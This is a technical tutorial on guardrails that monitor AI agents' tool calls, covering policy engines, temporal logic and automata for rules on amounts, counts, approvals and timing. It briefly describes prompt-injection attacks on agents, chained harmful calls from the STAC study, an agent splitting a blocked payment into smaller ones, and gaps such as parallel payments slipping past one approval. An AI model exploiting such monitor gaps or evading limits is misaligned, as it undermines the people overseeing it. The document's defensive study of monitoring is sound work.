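# Monitoring agent tool calls whose safety depends on arguments, counts and timing

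## Tool calls, traces and the rules that depend on history

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step and acts by asking other software to, for example, fetch a web page, send an email, move money or delete a record. Each of these structured requests is a tool call, which names a function to run and gives its arguments. Organisations that deploy agents write rules about which tool calls may run. Some rules concern a single call, such as a ban on refunds above 500 dollars. Others depend on earlier events, such as how much money left an account today or which web page an email address came from. To apply these, a program must record past events and compute over the record. Researchers in runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks a running system's recorded behaviour against a precise specification, were working on this problem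 long before language models could call tools.

### How a tool call reaches the outside world

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model only requests tool calls and the application runs them. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with one or more tool calls and stops. The application runs them, adds the results to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops for a reason other than a tool call, usually because it has an answer.

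That leaves a gap between the request and its execution, where a guardrail, a check outside the model, can stop or change the tool call. A guardrail works only where the deployer controls the execution. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, so the application usually receives the call and its result together, too late to stop the call.

*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, argues against relying on the model's instructions to enforce the rules. It reasons that a language model does not robustly tell commands from data, so text that an attacker plants in an email or a web page can displace the instructions, which is called prompt injection. Checks inside each tool's own code hold up better, but they scatter the security logic over many places, which makes it hard to audit.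 AWS therefore puts its check in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, but it cannot stop calls that bypass it.

Checking a rule about the past also requires a record of what happened. An event is one recorded occurrence, such as the model requesting a call, a tool returning a result or a person giving an approval, with its data and timestamp. A trace is the time-ordered sequence of these events. A policy is a precise rule that defines which traces are acceptable, and a monitor is a program that reads the trace event by event and reports each violation of a policy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results in the trace, but leaves out the model's internal reasoning.

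Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents a format that already supplies much of this material. Every call carries an identifier, the tool's name and its input. The matching result repeats the identifier and can add content and an error flag. None of these fields holds a time, so the software that writes the trace must timestamp each event. The format also has no field for where an address came from or whether anyone approved an action. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields per event for monitors that need history: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, the state before, the state after, and trust domain (roughly, how far to trust the place the data came from).

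### Rules that need only the pending call

A per-call rule depends only on the pending call, not on earlier events. Such rules can be written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for specifying who may do what. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of an agent that calls a refund tool for order 12345 with an amount of 450. The gateway turns this call into a request with four parts: a principal (the caller's identity, from a login token), an action (the tool's name), a resource (the gateway) and a context (the arguments). One rule permits the user "refund-agent" to process refunds below 500, so the call is allowed. A refund of 600 would be denied, because Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. A rule that forbids a call also overrides any rule that permits it.

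*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rules, each with a tool name, conditions on its arguments, and a verdict of allow or forbid. It also blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent then receives a message with the reason and carries on with its task, though a rule can also end the run or hand the decision to the user. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, the initial rules alone cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 2.5% with GPT-4o as the agent's model. This large effect makes sense even though the rules have no memory, since an agent asked to summarise a mailbox rarely needs a tool that sends money. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope any attack that stays within the permissions the task requires.

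*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides a rule into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's introductory example, the trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. The software hooks into the agent's loop before an action, after the action returns a result, and when the agent finishes.

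One benefit of leaving history out is speed. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), most of them at AWS, tested their engine on three example applications. It was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, two other open-source policy languages. Wang and colleagues measured average check times of 1.11 milliseconds for agents that control a robot and 2.83 milliseconds for agents that write code, whose whole runs took roughly 10 and 25 seconds respectively.

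Cedar also makes audits easier. It has no side effects or general loops, and it gives the same decision for the same request, data and rules, whatever order it evaluates the rules in. An auditor can therefore rerun an old decision without reconstructing everything else the agent did that day.

The third gain is automated analysis. Cedar's tools translate rules into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that decides whether any request could satisfy them. This took 75.1 milliseconds on average on Cutler and colleagues' examples. In an example from AWS, a rule grants bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an administrator edits the exception so that it applies only above 200 units. The edit loosens the rule, although the added condition makes it look stricter. The old rule refused the discount on an order for 73 limited-edition units, and the new one grants it.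 The analysis flags the new version as more permissive before anyone deploys it.

### Four rules that need the past

Consider an office agent that can read pages, look up contacts, send email, transfer money and delete records. Its owner wants four rules.

- R1: Transfers from one account stay within 5,000 in any 24 hours.
- R2: The agent sends at most three emails in any ten minutes.
- R3: The agent never emails an address that it learned from an untrusted page.
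- R4: The agent deletes a record only if someone approved the deletion of that same record within the last hour.

R1 requires a sum for each account, and R2 requires a count. Both are calculated over a window, the stretch of past time that a rule covers. The window slides, so "any 24 hours" does not reset at midnight. R3 has no time limit and depends on where an argument came from. R4 requires matching two events by both record and time.

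The trace below runs for just over a day, with times in minutes. The page at minute 0 is untrusted, and `transfer(A, 2000)` moves 2,000 out of account A.

| Minute | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `read_page` returns x@outside.example | fine |
| 5 | `transfer(A, 2000)` | fine |
| 6 | `lookup_contact` returns b@firm.example | fine |
| 10 | `transfer(B, 4000)` | fine |
| 20 | `transfer(A, 2000)` | fine |
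| 25 | email to b@firm.example | fine |
| 30 | `transfer(A, 2000)` | breaks R1, blocked |
| 35 | email to x@outside.example | breaks R3, blocked |
| 40 | `approve(r7)` | fine |
| 120 | `delete(r7)` | breaks R4, blocked |
| 1450 | `transfer(A, 2000)` | fine |

The transfer at minute 30 would bring the total from account A to 6,000, which would break R1. The call is identical to the ones at minutes 5 and 20, so a rule that checks only the call must block all three or none. Checking the time as well does not help, because the time does not determine how much has already left the account. A lower limit per transfer does not help either, since six transfers of 1,000 also break R1. The transfer at minute 10 brings the combined total from both accounts to 6,000, but R1 allows it because the rule counts each account separately.

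A per-call rule that allows only addresses at firm.example would block the email at minute 35, but it would also block a message to an outside customer whose address the user had typed in. Sending to x@outside.example is unacceptable because the agent got the address from an untrusted page, and the address alone doesn't show where it came from. Kekatos and colleagues describe the same difficulty in two banking runs that cannot be distinguished by their final call alone. Both consist of the same three calls: read the inbox, fetch past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email.

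The call `delete(r7)` at minute 120 is too late because it comes 80 minutes after the approval. The same call would have been acceptable at minute 90. An approval for a different record would not have made the call acceptable at either time.

Whether the last transfer is allowed depends on which earlier requests the monitor counts. At minute 1450 the 24-hour window reaches back to minute 10, so it excludes the transfer at minute 5 but includes the one at minute 20. With the new transfer, the total is 4,000. A monitor that also counted the request at minute 30, which the guardrail blocked, would reach 6,000 and refuse a legitimate payment. The trace must therefore distinguish calls that the agent requested from calls that ran. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AWS's gateway can do this because it records a permitted call that completes as a response event and a denied call as an error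 event, and a condition on responses ignores the errors.

Nothing in the trace breaks R2. The agent attempts two emails and sends one.

### How much history the per-call engines can hold

Kekatos and colleagues say that typical rules in this family inspect the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session. They acknowledge that some of the three engines keep state, and that a stateful rule can check a finite history with enough custom code. They object that each application then needs its own code, which is hard to audit or reuse.

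Cedar is the strictest of the three because a standard Cedar rule considers only the current request. An application that uses Cedar directly could add up the day's transfers and pass the total in the context, which would reduce R1 to a simple comparison. But Cedar's analysis would not cover the code that adds up the transfers, and that code would be the real monitor. This approach is awkward at AWS's gateway because rules there can use only the caller's identity, the tool and its input arguments, according to AWS's *Schema constraints* (other AWS pages add the clock), and there is no field for a running total. AWS offers a separate language, Dogwood, which extends Cedar, for conditions on a session's history.

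AgentSpec is more flexible. Its checks are ordinary Python functions that can receive the agent's trajectory so far, so a programmer could write one that sums earlier transfers. Wang and colleagues define a trajectory as a sequence of states and actions, without times, so the programmer would have to supply timestamps as well as write the arithmetic. The rule itself would still look short and readable, but the function it calls would contain all the difficult logic.

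Progent accounts for history by updating its rules. After a tool result, a language model may propose new rules, and a solver checks whether they allow any call that the old ones did not. If they do, they need approval; otherwise they take effect at once. In Shi and colleagues' example, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, alice, and the new rules then allow Slack messages to alice only. Progent could partly enforce R1 this way. After the transfers at minutes 5 and 20, new rules could cap the next transfer from A at 1,000, and the call at minute 30 would fail. But a language model would have to do the subtraction to set that cap. When the first transfer leaves the window a day later, raising the cap again would also count as an expansion and need approval, unless the deployer allows every expansion automatically and loses the protection.

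### Attacks, accidents and safety properties

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attacker can lead an agent through a chain of tool calls that each look harmless and do damage only in combination. Agents can also do such damage without an attacker. In *Music To Build Agents By*, Brooker, an engineer at AWS, compares agents to the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water when the basin is already full. Brooker considers this persistence a more common problem than hostile instructions or hallucination. An agent trying to be helpful can break R1 if it splits a large payment into smaller ones because the large one failed.

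All four rules are safety properties, which means that any violation can be detected after finitely many events and no later event can repair it. If the transfer at minute 30 had gone through, it would have broken R1 whatever the agent did next. "Every complaint eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because a reply could always come later. The monitor never has to wait for later events to check R1 to R4, and a guardrail with the right history can decide each call before it runs.

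## Deciding whether a rule is beyond a finite-state monitor

A guardrail can enforce some rules by keeping only a few bits of history, however long the agent runs. Other rules need memory that grows with the number of records, accounts or recent transfers. Rules of the first kind have the simplest and fastest monitors, so it is worth working out which kind a rule is before choosing a tool. None of R1 to R4 is of the first kind without some qualification.

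### Building a propositional monitor

An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. A propositional monitor is an automaton whose inputs are a fixed set of yes-or-no facts about each event. One example of a rule is that an agent must authenticate before it accesses any data.

The builder starts by choosing the facts, and two are enough here. `auth` is true of an event that records a successful login, and `access` is true of a call to any tool that reads or writes data. Choosing facts is easy to get wrong. If `auth` were true of the login request instead of its result, the monitor would allow access to the data after a failed login. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which checks temporal rules on agent runs, takes its facts from learned groups that mix different kinds of events. The "write" group, for example, contains some of the agent's responses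 as well as its tool actions.

The builder then writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose operators refer to other positions in the sequence of events. The formula `once p` is true at an event if p is true at that event or some earlier one, and `always p` means that p is true at every event. The rule becomes `always (access → once auth)`.

*Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) describes how software usually compiles the formula into an automaton. The software first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states, and then converts that into a deterministic one, which always has exactly one next state. For the authentication rule, the result has three states.

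| Current state | `auth` event | `access` event | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login yet | Logged in | Violated | No login yet |
| Logged in | Logged in | Logged in | Logged in |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor does one table lookup per event. In the experiments in *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now*, the time per event settled at around 0.001 milliseconds and did not grow with trace length. No event moves the monitor out of the "Violated" state, as a safety property requires.

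Compiling a formula into a monitor keeps only the formula's safety part. An example from Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, is a traffic light that must stay red after a button press until it turns green. A light that stays red forever breaks the formula, but the monitor never reports it because the light could still turn green.

For a formula about the past, *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) replaces the automaton with two bits per subformula, which store its value at the current event and at the previous one. These bits are enough because `once auth` is true now if `auth` is true now or if `once auth` was true one event ago. The authentication formula has four subformulas (`access`, `auth`, `once auth` and the implication), so the monitor needs eight bits however many calls the agent makes. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) instead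 rewrites the formula after each event into the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. A deployer can then add or drop rules without compiling anything, and can put the rewritten formula into a prompt to steer the model away from a violation.

Finite-state monitors can check more than whether one event came before another. Havelund and Roşu include an operator that is true if one event has happened and a second has not happened since, so a monitor can check that a user has logged in and not logged out again. "No email after the agent has opened any untrusted page", a crude version of R3, needs one bit to record whether such a page has been opened. "At most five deletions in a session" needs six states for the counts zero to five and one more for a violation.

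Some finite-state rules have no LTL formula. Wolper showed in 1983 that propositional LTL is limited in what it can express, and several later extensions give it the expressive power of automata (Havelund and Peled, *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification*). For example, LTL cannot express the rule that every second transfer must carry a reviewer's name, even though two states are enough to track odd and even transfers. A builder who cannot find a formula should therefore try to draw the automaton before giving up on a finite-state monitor.

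### Which record did someone approve?

The formula `always (delete → once approve)` has the same form as the authentication rule, but it does not capture R4 because it accepts a trace in which someone approves r7 and the agent deletes r8. The monitor receives "approve, delete" whether the agent deletes r7 or r8, so it gives both runs the same verdict, and no formula over these two facts can distinguish them.

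The problem appears when Kekatos and colleagues replay a recorded attack from STAC, in which the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool that confirms a deletion, and then deletes a record. Their most generic rules keep only each action's type and the attack chain's number. The confirmation comes before the deletion, so these rules raise no violation, and they would still raise none if the confirmation had named a different record.

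One fix is to give each record its own pair of facts, such as `approve_r7` and `delete_r7`, but the monitor must then store which records have an approval, and k records have 2^k possible subsets. This fix also leaves out any record created after the facts are defined.

Even if a finite automaton can read each record's name directly, it cannot check that every deletion follows an approval of the same record when the set of records is infinite. Suppose an automaton with n states could do this, for some n. We take n + 1 different records and, for each one, start the automaton afresh and feed it only that record's approval. Since there are only n states, two of the runs, say those for r1 and r2, end in the same state. If we then feed both runs the deletion of r1, the automaton gives the same verdict in both. But the deletion is allowed after the approval of r1 and forbidden after the approval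 of r2, so one of the verdicts is wrong.

Real identifiers have a maximum length, so the set is finite, but the automaton would still be impractically large. Eight hexadecimal digits allow about 4.3 billion names, and the automaton needs a different state for every subset of them. Peled and Havelund give algorithms for both propositional monitoring and monitoring with variables over event data, and they describe the latter as "drastically more challenging".

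### Counting states for counts and windows

A limit of five calls per account needs six states for one account, one for each count from zero to five. With 100 accounts, the monitor needs a separate state for every combination of counts, which makes 6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^77, states. No automaton can merge any of these states, because if two combinations differ on some account, further calls on that account will break the limit sooner in one than in the other.

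This number is the size of a table with one row per state, but a program does not have to store that table. It can hold the same information in a hundred three-bit counters, which take 300 bits. So for a fixed list of accounts, the number of states rules out compiling the rule into an explicit automaton, but it does not make the rule hard to check. Memory becomes a problem only when the list is open-ended.

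Time is a separate difficulty because the order of events does not determine how far apart they are. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a small log for a policy that lets an agent export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent. MonPoly, a monitor for rules with data and time, accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. A propositional monitor would have received the same two facts in the same order in both cases.

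A sliding window needs more states than a single deadline. For example, if an account is limited to three calls in any 24 hours, with times rounded to the minute, the monitor must track the age of each call rather than just a running count, because each call leaves the window at its own time. With up to three calls and 1,440 possible ages, which calls may share, there are 1443 × 1442 × 1441 / 6, or about 500 million, possible states. Again the automaton cannot merge any of them. If two sets of ages differ, then at some minute they will leave different numbers of calls in the window, and a burst of calls in that minute will break the limit sooner in one case than in the other. As with the counters, a program can store the same information compactly, here as three ages of 11 bits each.

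R2 allows three emails in any ten minutes. If each email's age is rounded to the minute, there are ten possible ages, and the same formula gives only 286 states. A finite-state monitor can therefore check R2 if the rule's owner accepts an error of up to a minute at the edge of the window. Rounding to the second increases the number of states to about 36 million.

R1 is harder because it caps the total amount transferred, not the number of transfers. Thousands of small transfers can fit under 5,000, and the monitor must store the age and amount of each so that it can subtract the amount when the transfer leaves the window. Approximation saves memory in the simpler problem of counting. Datar, Gionis and colleagues (2002), in *Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows*, estimate how many of the last N bits in a stream are ones, to within a factor of 1 + ε, with memory on the order of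 (1/ε) log² N bits. They also prove that no algorithm for this problem can use memory that grows more slowly. However, a guardrail that relies on an estimate will sometimes give the wrong verdict on calls close to the limit.

### Partial repairs

The simplest repair is to keep the propositional monitor and make the data finite. An agent that deploys software may have only three targets: test, staging and production. "Deploy to a target only after someone has approved that target" then needs six facts, an approval and a deployment for each target. The monitor needs a state for each of the eight possible sets of approved targets, plus a violated state. Grouping values can also work, for example when a rule depends only on whether a recipient is inside or outside the firm. *MENTOR* (2026), a guardrail for agents that use tools, expresses the order of tool calls in LTL and handles argument values,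 which may come from unbounded sets, with separate constraints for a solver. R4 is harder to split this way, because the order matters only between an approval and a deletion that name the same record.

Counters replace the table of combinations with arithmetic, and they suit totals that never expire, such as calls in a session. They fail on sliding windows because a counter at 4,000 does not show how much of that total will have expired an hour from now. Resetting the counter at midnight would let an agent send 5,000 just before midnight and 5,000 just after.

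Timed automata add clocks, which *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* (2019) defines as real-valued variables that all advance at the same rate. A transition can reset a clock to zero or require that it satisfy a condition such as c ≤ 60. One clock is enough to enforce R4 on a single record. An approval resets the clock, and a deletion is legitimate only while the clock reads at most 60 minutes. Three clocks used in rotation can enforce R2 without rounding. Each email resets the clock that has run longest, and a new email breaks the rule if that clock has not yet reached ten minutes. But the designer must fix the number of clocks in advance, while R4 needs one for each record with a live approval and R1 needs one for each transfer in the window, together with its amount.

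*Symbolic Monitoring* adds variables, arithmetic and unknown parameters to timed automata. The resulting monitor can identify which users withdrew more than half of a bank's total withdrawals within seven days, and in which periods. It is no longer finite-state, because its variables range over an infinite set.

Register automata handle rules about equality rather than time. They have finitely many states and a fixed number of registers, each of which can hold one value from an infinite set. The automaton can only store, copy and erase these values and test whether two are equal. Stefański (2024) explains in *The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets* that the model needs such limits because a machine with an unrestricted infinite set of states could recognise anything. In one of Stefański's examples, the automaton accepts sequences with at most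 three different values by storing each new value until its three registers are full. The same machine would enforce "the agent emails at most three different people in a session", even though the addresses come from an unbounded set.

A register automaton cannot monitor R4, even without the one-hour limit. A violation is a deletion whose record appears in no earlier approval. *Pumping Constants for Infinite Alphabets* (Danieli, 2026) discusses the matching formal problem of recognising sequences whose last value has not occurred before. A register automaton can do this only if it is allowed to guess, that is, to load a register with an arbitrary value before that value arrives, and a live monitor cannot do that. With five registers and six approved records, at least one approved record is in no register, so the automaton must treat it exactly like an unapproved record.

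*A Finite Exact Representation of Register Automata Configurations* (2014) cites a proof that register automata are equivalent to timed automata when their values can be compared for order as well as equality. R4 is a problem for both models because the number of clocks or registers must be fixed before the number of records is known.

### One small monitor per record

Parametric trace slicing removes that limit by creating monitors as parameter values appear. In *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, Roşu and Chen (2011) split a trace into one slice for each binding, which is an assignment of concrete values to the rule's parameters. An ordinary monitor then runs on each slice. Events that don't mention a parameter, such as the start of a session, go into every slice.

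Their example, which is close to the authentication rule, requires a server to authenticate each key before using it. The trace is authenticate k1, authenticate k3, use k3, use k2, authenticate k2, use k1, use k2, use k3. The slice for k3 is "authenticate, use, use", which satisfies the rule. The slice for k2 is "use, authenticate, use", so its monitor reports a violation at the first use. With only the facts and no keys, the whole trace would pass because it begins with an authentication.

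Slicing the trace by record lets a monitor check the ordering in R4, and the per-record monitor can be as small as the three-state table above. Roşu and Chen's method accepts any kind of monitor for the slices, so each record can also have its own clock to check the one-hour limit. The slice monitors can also contain counters, as in another of their examples, where a pair of counters for each action tracks how often it succeeds. R3 becomes an ordering rule per address if the trace already records which addresses came from untrusted pages. Memory use grows with the number of bindings unless the tool can discard monitors that no longer matter.

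For some rules, the verdict depends on several slices together. Suppose an agent may delete a record only if at least one of the record's managers has approved, and r7 has two managers, Ann and Bob. Bob approves and the agent deletes r7. The slice for r7 and Bob is fine, but the slice for r7 and Ann contains a deletion and no approval. Under the definition in *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017), a trace is acceptable only if every slice is, so the monitor reports a violation that did not happen. The rule has the form "for every record there is some manager", and slicing cannot express the "some". Roşu and Chen allow parameters only at the outermost level of a rule. They explain that many tools share this restriction because nested parameters are harder to understand and tend to slow monitors down.

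Sums can have the same problem. "No account supplies more than half of the day's transfers" compares one account's total with the total over all accounts, and no single account's slice contains both. R1 needs no such comparison, so it can be sliced by account, but each account's monitor must still compute a sum over a sliding window, which requires more than a finite automaton. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) has variables over data values and operators with time limits. It allows "for every" and "there is" anywhere in a formula, and an extension adds sums and counts.

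### Why not just write code?

A programmer can enforce R4 with a dictionary that maps each record to the time of its latest approval, plus one comparison before each deletion. They can enforce R1 with a list of recent transfers for each account. None of the limits above applies to an ordinary program, and every monitor in this field is an ordinary program. Kekatos and colleagues' case for a logic therefore rests on audit, reuse and correctness.

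The audit argument is clearest for details that a short function settles implicitly, such as whether an approval that is exactly 60 minutes old still counts, or whether a blocked transfer uses up part of the limit. In a formula, these choices appear in the bounds of the time interval and the name of the event. In code, they may depend on a comparison operator in one file and the order of two statements in another.

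A rule in a shared logic can also run on more than one engine, so a team can compare the engines' verdicts. A team with one custom function has no second implementation to check it against. Kekatos and colleagues ran their generic rules on STAC's 483 attack chains with MonPoly, DejaVu, and VeriMon, whose core has a machine-checked proof of correctness. All three monitors flagged the same 347 chains, as did the researchers' own reference monitor. This agreement is limited evidence, though, because the rules are very simple, and the researchers say that a set of keyword rules would have reached the same verdicts.

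A monitor that uses a logic still needs custom code to turn tool calls into events. Kekatos and colleagues found two mistakes in theirs that no change to the formulas would have fixed. The text "ack", which was meant to detect approvals, matched unrelated Slack tools, and the code counted some read-only lookups as approvals or payments. On the AgentDojo benchmark, correcting the mistakes raised the share of successful attacks that the rules flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

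A short, well-tested function is a sensible choice for one limit in one application. The argument for using a logic gets stronger as more applications share the rules, and further still when the people who must approve the rules do not read the code.

### A checklist for sorting a rule

Kekatos and colleagues sort agent policies by whether they need the current call, earlier data, or a limit on elapsed time. They exclude policies about the meaning of free text, which monitors of this kind cannot evaluate. The questions here sort policies in a similar way.

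1. Does the verdict depend on what a piece of text means, such as whether an email is insulting? If so, no monitor described here can decide it without a classifier that turns the judgement into a recorded fact.
2. Can the same call be acceptable after one history and unacceptable after another? If not, it is a per-call rule.
3. Does the rule match a value in one event against a value in another, or keep a separate tally for each value? If the values come from a short list that is known in advance, give each its own facts. If they come from an open-ended set, the rule depends on data.
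4. Does the rule mention a duration? Choose the coarsest rounding that its owner will accept and count the possible sets of ages. A few hundred states are manageable, and millions mean that the rule depends on time.
5. Does the rule add up amounts or count events? A small cap without a window or a grouping is finite-state. A sum over a sliding window is not, for practical purposes.

A rule that needs history but triggers none of the warnings in the last three questions is finite-state.

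| Rule | Class | Simplest adequate monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above 500 | Per-call | A condition on the arguments |
| Authenticate before any data access | Finite-state | Three-state automaton |
| At most five deletions in a session | Finite-state | Seven-state automaton |
| R2: three emails in ten minutes | Finite-state if rounded to the minute, otherwise time-dependent | 286 states, or three clocks |
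| R3: no email to an address from an untrusted page | Data-dependent | Slicing by address |
| R4: delete only within an hour of approval | Data- and time-dependent | Slicing by record, with one clock each |
| R1: 5,000 per account in 24 hours | Data- and time-dependent | A windowed sum for each account |

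## Writing rules over arguments and time

MFOTL can express R4, the rule about approving deletions, as `delete(r) and not once[0,60] approve(r)`. This formula describes a violation, not permitted behaviour. A monitor evaluates it at every event and reports each record r that the agent tries to delete without an approval from the last 60 minutes. The formulas here follow MonPoly's notation, except that MonPoly writes the operators in capitals and shortens `previous` to `PREV`.

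### Events as small tables

A predicate is a name with a fixed number of arguments, such as `approve(r)` or `transfer(a, v)`. Each position in the trace is called a time point. At each time point, the monitor has one table per predicate, and each event adds a row to its predicate's table. At minute 5 of the running trace, the `transfer` table has the single row (A, 2000) and the other tables are empty. If the agent sent one email to two people, the `email` table would have two rows at that time point.

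A time point is a place in the order of events, while a timestamp is a reading of the clock. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains that two time points can share a timestamp and still be ordered, but events within one time point have no order. If a gateway that logs in whole seconds puts a deletion and a slightly later approval into the same time point, the approval counts as if it had come in time.

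The rows are flat lists of values, but tool calls usually arrive as nested JSON. In plain MFOTL, the software that writes the trace must therefore flatten each call into predicates, and a rule cannot use any argument that this step drops. *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types* extends the logic to nested data.

A variable that appears twice in a formula must have the same value in both places, so the two r's in R4 tie each deletion to an approval of the same record. A quantifier can also bind a variable: `exists m. approve(m, r)` is true if at least one person m approved r, and `forall m. approve(m, r)` is true if every m did. A variable without a quantifier is free, and the monitor reports its values. In R4, r is free, so the monitor's reports identify the record.

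### Looking back with previous, once and since

`previous p` is true if p was true at the time point directly before the current one. Guardrails seldom need it on its own, because any unrelated event in between changes the result, and agents often run several calls in parallel.

An interval limits how far back `once` looks, so `once[0,60] p` is true if p was true at some time point with a timestamp at most 60 minutes old. Square brackets include the endpoint, so an approval exactly 60 minutes old counts under `[0,60]` but not under `[0,60)`. The examples here use minutes, but MonPoly's default unit is one second, so on an ordinary log `[0,60]` would make approvals expire after a minute, and the rule's author must write `[0,60m]` instead.

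`since` combines two formulas, A and B. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, define it in a way that amounts to the following. `A since[a,b] B` is true at time point i if there is a time point j, no later than i, such that:

- B is true at j;
- the timestamp of i minus the timestamp of j lies between a and b;
- A is true at every time point k with j < k ≤ i.

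`A since[a,b] B` means that B happened between a and b minutes ago and A has been true at every event after that, including the current one. A does not have to be true at j. `once[a,b] B` is short for `true since[a,b] B`, where the third condition always holds.

### From the requirement to the formula

R4 allows a deletion only within an hour of an approval for the same record. Its translation has four steps.

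1. Choose the predicates. `delete(r)` is a pending call to delete r, and `approve(r)` is a person's approval of that deletion.
2. Write the policy for every record at every time point: `always forall r. (delete(r) implies once[0,60] approve(r))`.
3. Negate the part in brackets. An implication fails only when its first half is true and its second half is false, which gives `delete(r) and not once[0,60] approve(r)`.
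4. Leave out `always` and the quantifier. The monitor already checks every time point, and r has to stay free for the report to name the record.

On the running trace, the `delete` table is empty except at minute 120, when it contains r7, so the rule can only be broken then. The approval of r7 is 80 minutes old at that point, so `once[0,60] approve(r)` has no rows. Subtracting the second table from the first leaves r7, and the monitor reports a violation for that record. If r7 had been deleted at minute 90 instead, both tables would have contained it and the result would have been empty.

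Weaker versions of the formula give different verdicts. The table compares them on three possible calls, given only the approval of r7 at minute 40.

| Condition after `delete(r) and not` | `delete(r7)` at 90 | `delete(r8)` at 90 | `delete(r7)` at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `once[0,60] approve(r)` | fine | violation | violation |
| `once[0,60] exists s. approve(s)` | fine | fine | violation |
| `once approve(r)` | fine | violation | fine |
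| `once exists s. approve(s)` | fine | fine | fine |

The second row drops the link between the records, so an approval of r7 also covers r8. The third row drops the interval, so the approval never expires. The last row is the propositional rule "some approval came first", which accepts all three calls. Every version accepts the legitimate deletion, so testing only permitted calls would not reveal the mistakes.

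### The same action at different times

The 24-hour consent rule that Kekatos and colleagues wrote for exports, T1, has the same structure as R4. So does their rule T3, which requires authorisation within eight hours before the agent executes an action. With timestamps in hours, the violation formulas are:

- T1: `export(o) and not once[0,24] consent(o)`
- T3: `execute(x) and not once[0,8] request(x)`

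Each log repeats one action on one object and renews the permission before the last attempt. MonPoly gave these verdicts:

| Rule | Action | Age of latest permission | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | `export(1)` | 12 hours | fine |
| T1 | `export(1)` | 48 hours | violation |
| T1 | `export(1)` | 10 hours | fine |
| T3 | `execute(5)` | 6 hours | fine |
| T3 | `execute(5)` | 40 hours | violation |
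| T3 | `execute(5)` | 4 hours | fine |

The violations differ from the permitted actions only in elapsed time. Kekatos and colleagues wrote the logs themselves because none of the three agent-security benchmarks they studied records timestamps. The logs therefore show what the logic can express, but not how accurately such rules would catch harmful actions in real use.

Both rules also show how easily a formula can differ from its description. The text describes T1's consent as less than 24 hours old, but `[0,24]` also accepts consent that is exactly 24 hours old. If the logging software rounds times down to whole hours, the rule can accept consent that is almost 25 hours old. In T3, the predicate `request` stands for an authorisation. This name is risky because "request" in an agent's trace usually means that the model asked for a call. The interval starts at zero, so a `request` logged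 at the current time point counts as authorisation. If the software logged the model's own request as `request(5)`, every execution would therefore count as authorised.

### Approvals that run out or get revoked

`once` cannot express that an approval is good for a single use. Suppose an agent pays invoices, `pay(n)` is a pending payment of invoice n, and `paid(n)` records that the payment went through. The rule "each approval covers one payment and lasts an hour" has this violation formula:

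`pay(n) and not ((not paid(n)) since[0,60] approve(n))`

The part after the first `not` is true if someone approved invoice n within the last hour and no payment of it has gone through since. It has to use `paid` rather than `pay`, because the pending call would make `not pay(n)` false at the current time point, and the rule would block every payment.

AWS's Dogwood language has the same operator. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* allows a transfer only if no transfer has completed since the latest approval, with a completed balance lookup serving as the approval. The rule likewise matches on responses so that the pending request does not block itself. But the example does not compare arguments, so a lookup for one account allows a transfer to any other. Another example in the guide fixes this by requiring the account in the lookup's output to equal the transfer's destination.

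Matching on completed payments leaves a gap. If the agent sends two payment calls at once, neither has completed when the monitor checks the other, and both pass on one approval. Counting earlier requests instead closes the gap, and here `previous` is useful because it leaves out the pending call:

`pay(n) and not (once[0,60] approve(n) and previous ((not pay(n)) since approve(n)))`

The separate `once` measures the hour from the pending call. If the interval were inside `previous`, the monitor would measure the approval's age at the preceding event and could accept an approval that had since expired. A drawback of this version is that a failed payment also uses up the approval.

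Revocation needs only one more predicate. "Still valid unless revoked" is `(not revoke(n)) since approve(n)`, and this formula combines it with the one-hour limit and single use:

`pay(n) and not ((not (paid(n) or revoke(n))) since[0,60] approve(n))`

| Minute | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | `approve(n3)` | fine |
| 50 | `revoke(n3)` | fine |
| 60 | `pay(n3)` | violation, approval revoked |
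| 65 | `approve(n3)` | fine |
| 70 | `pay(n3)` | fine |
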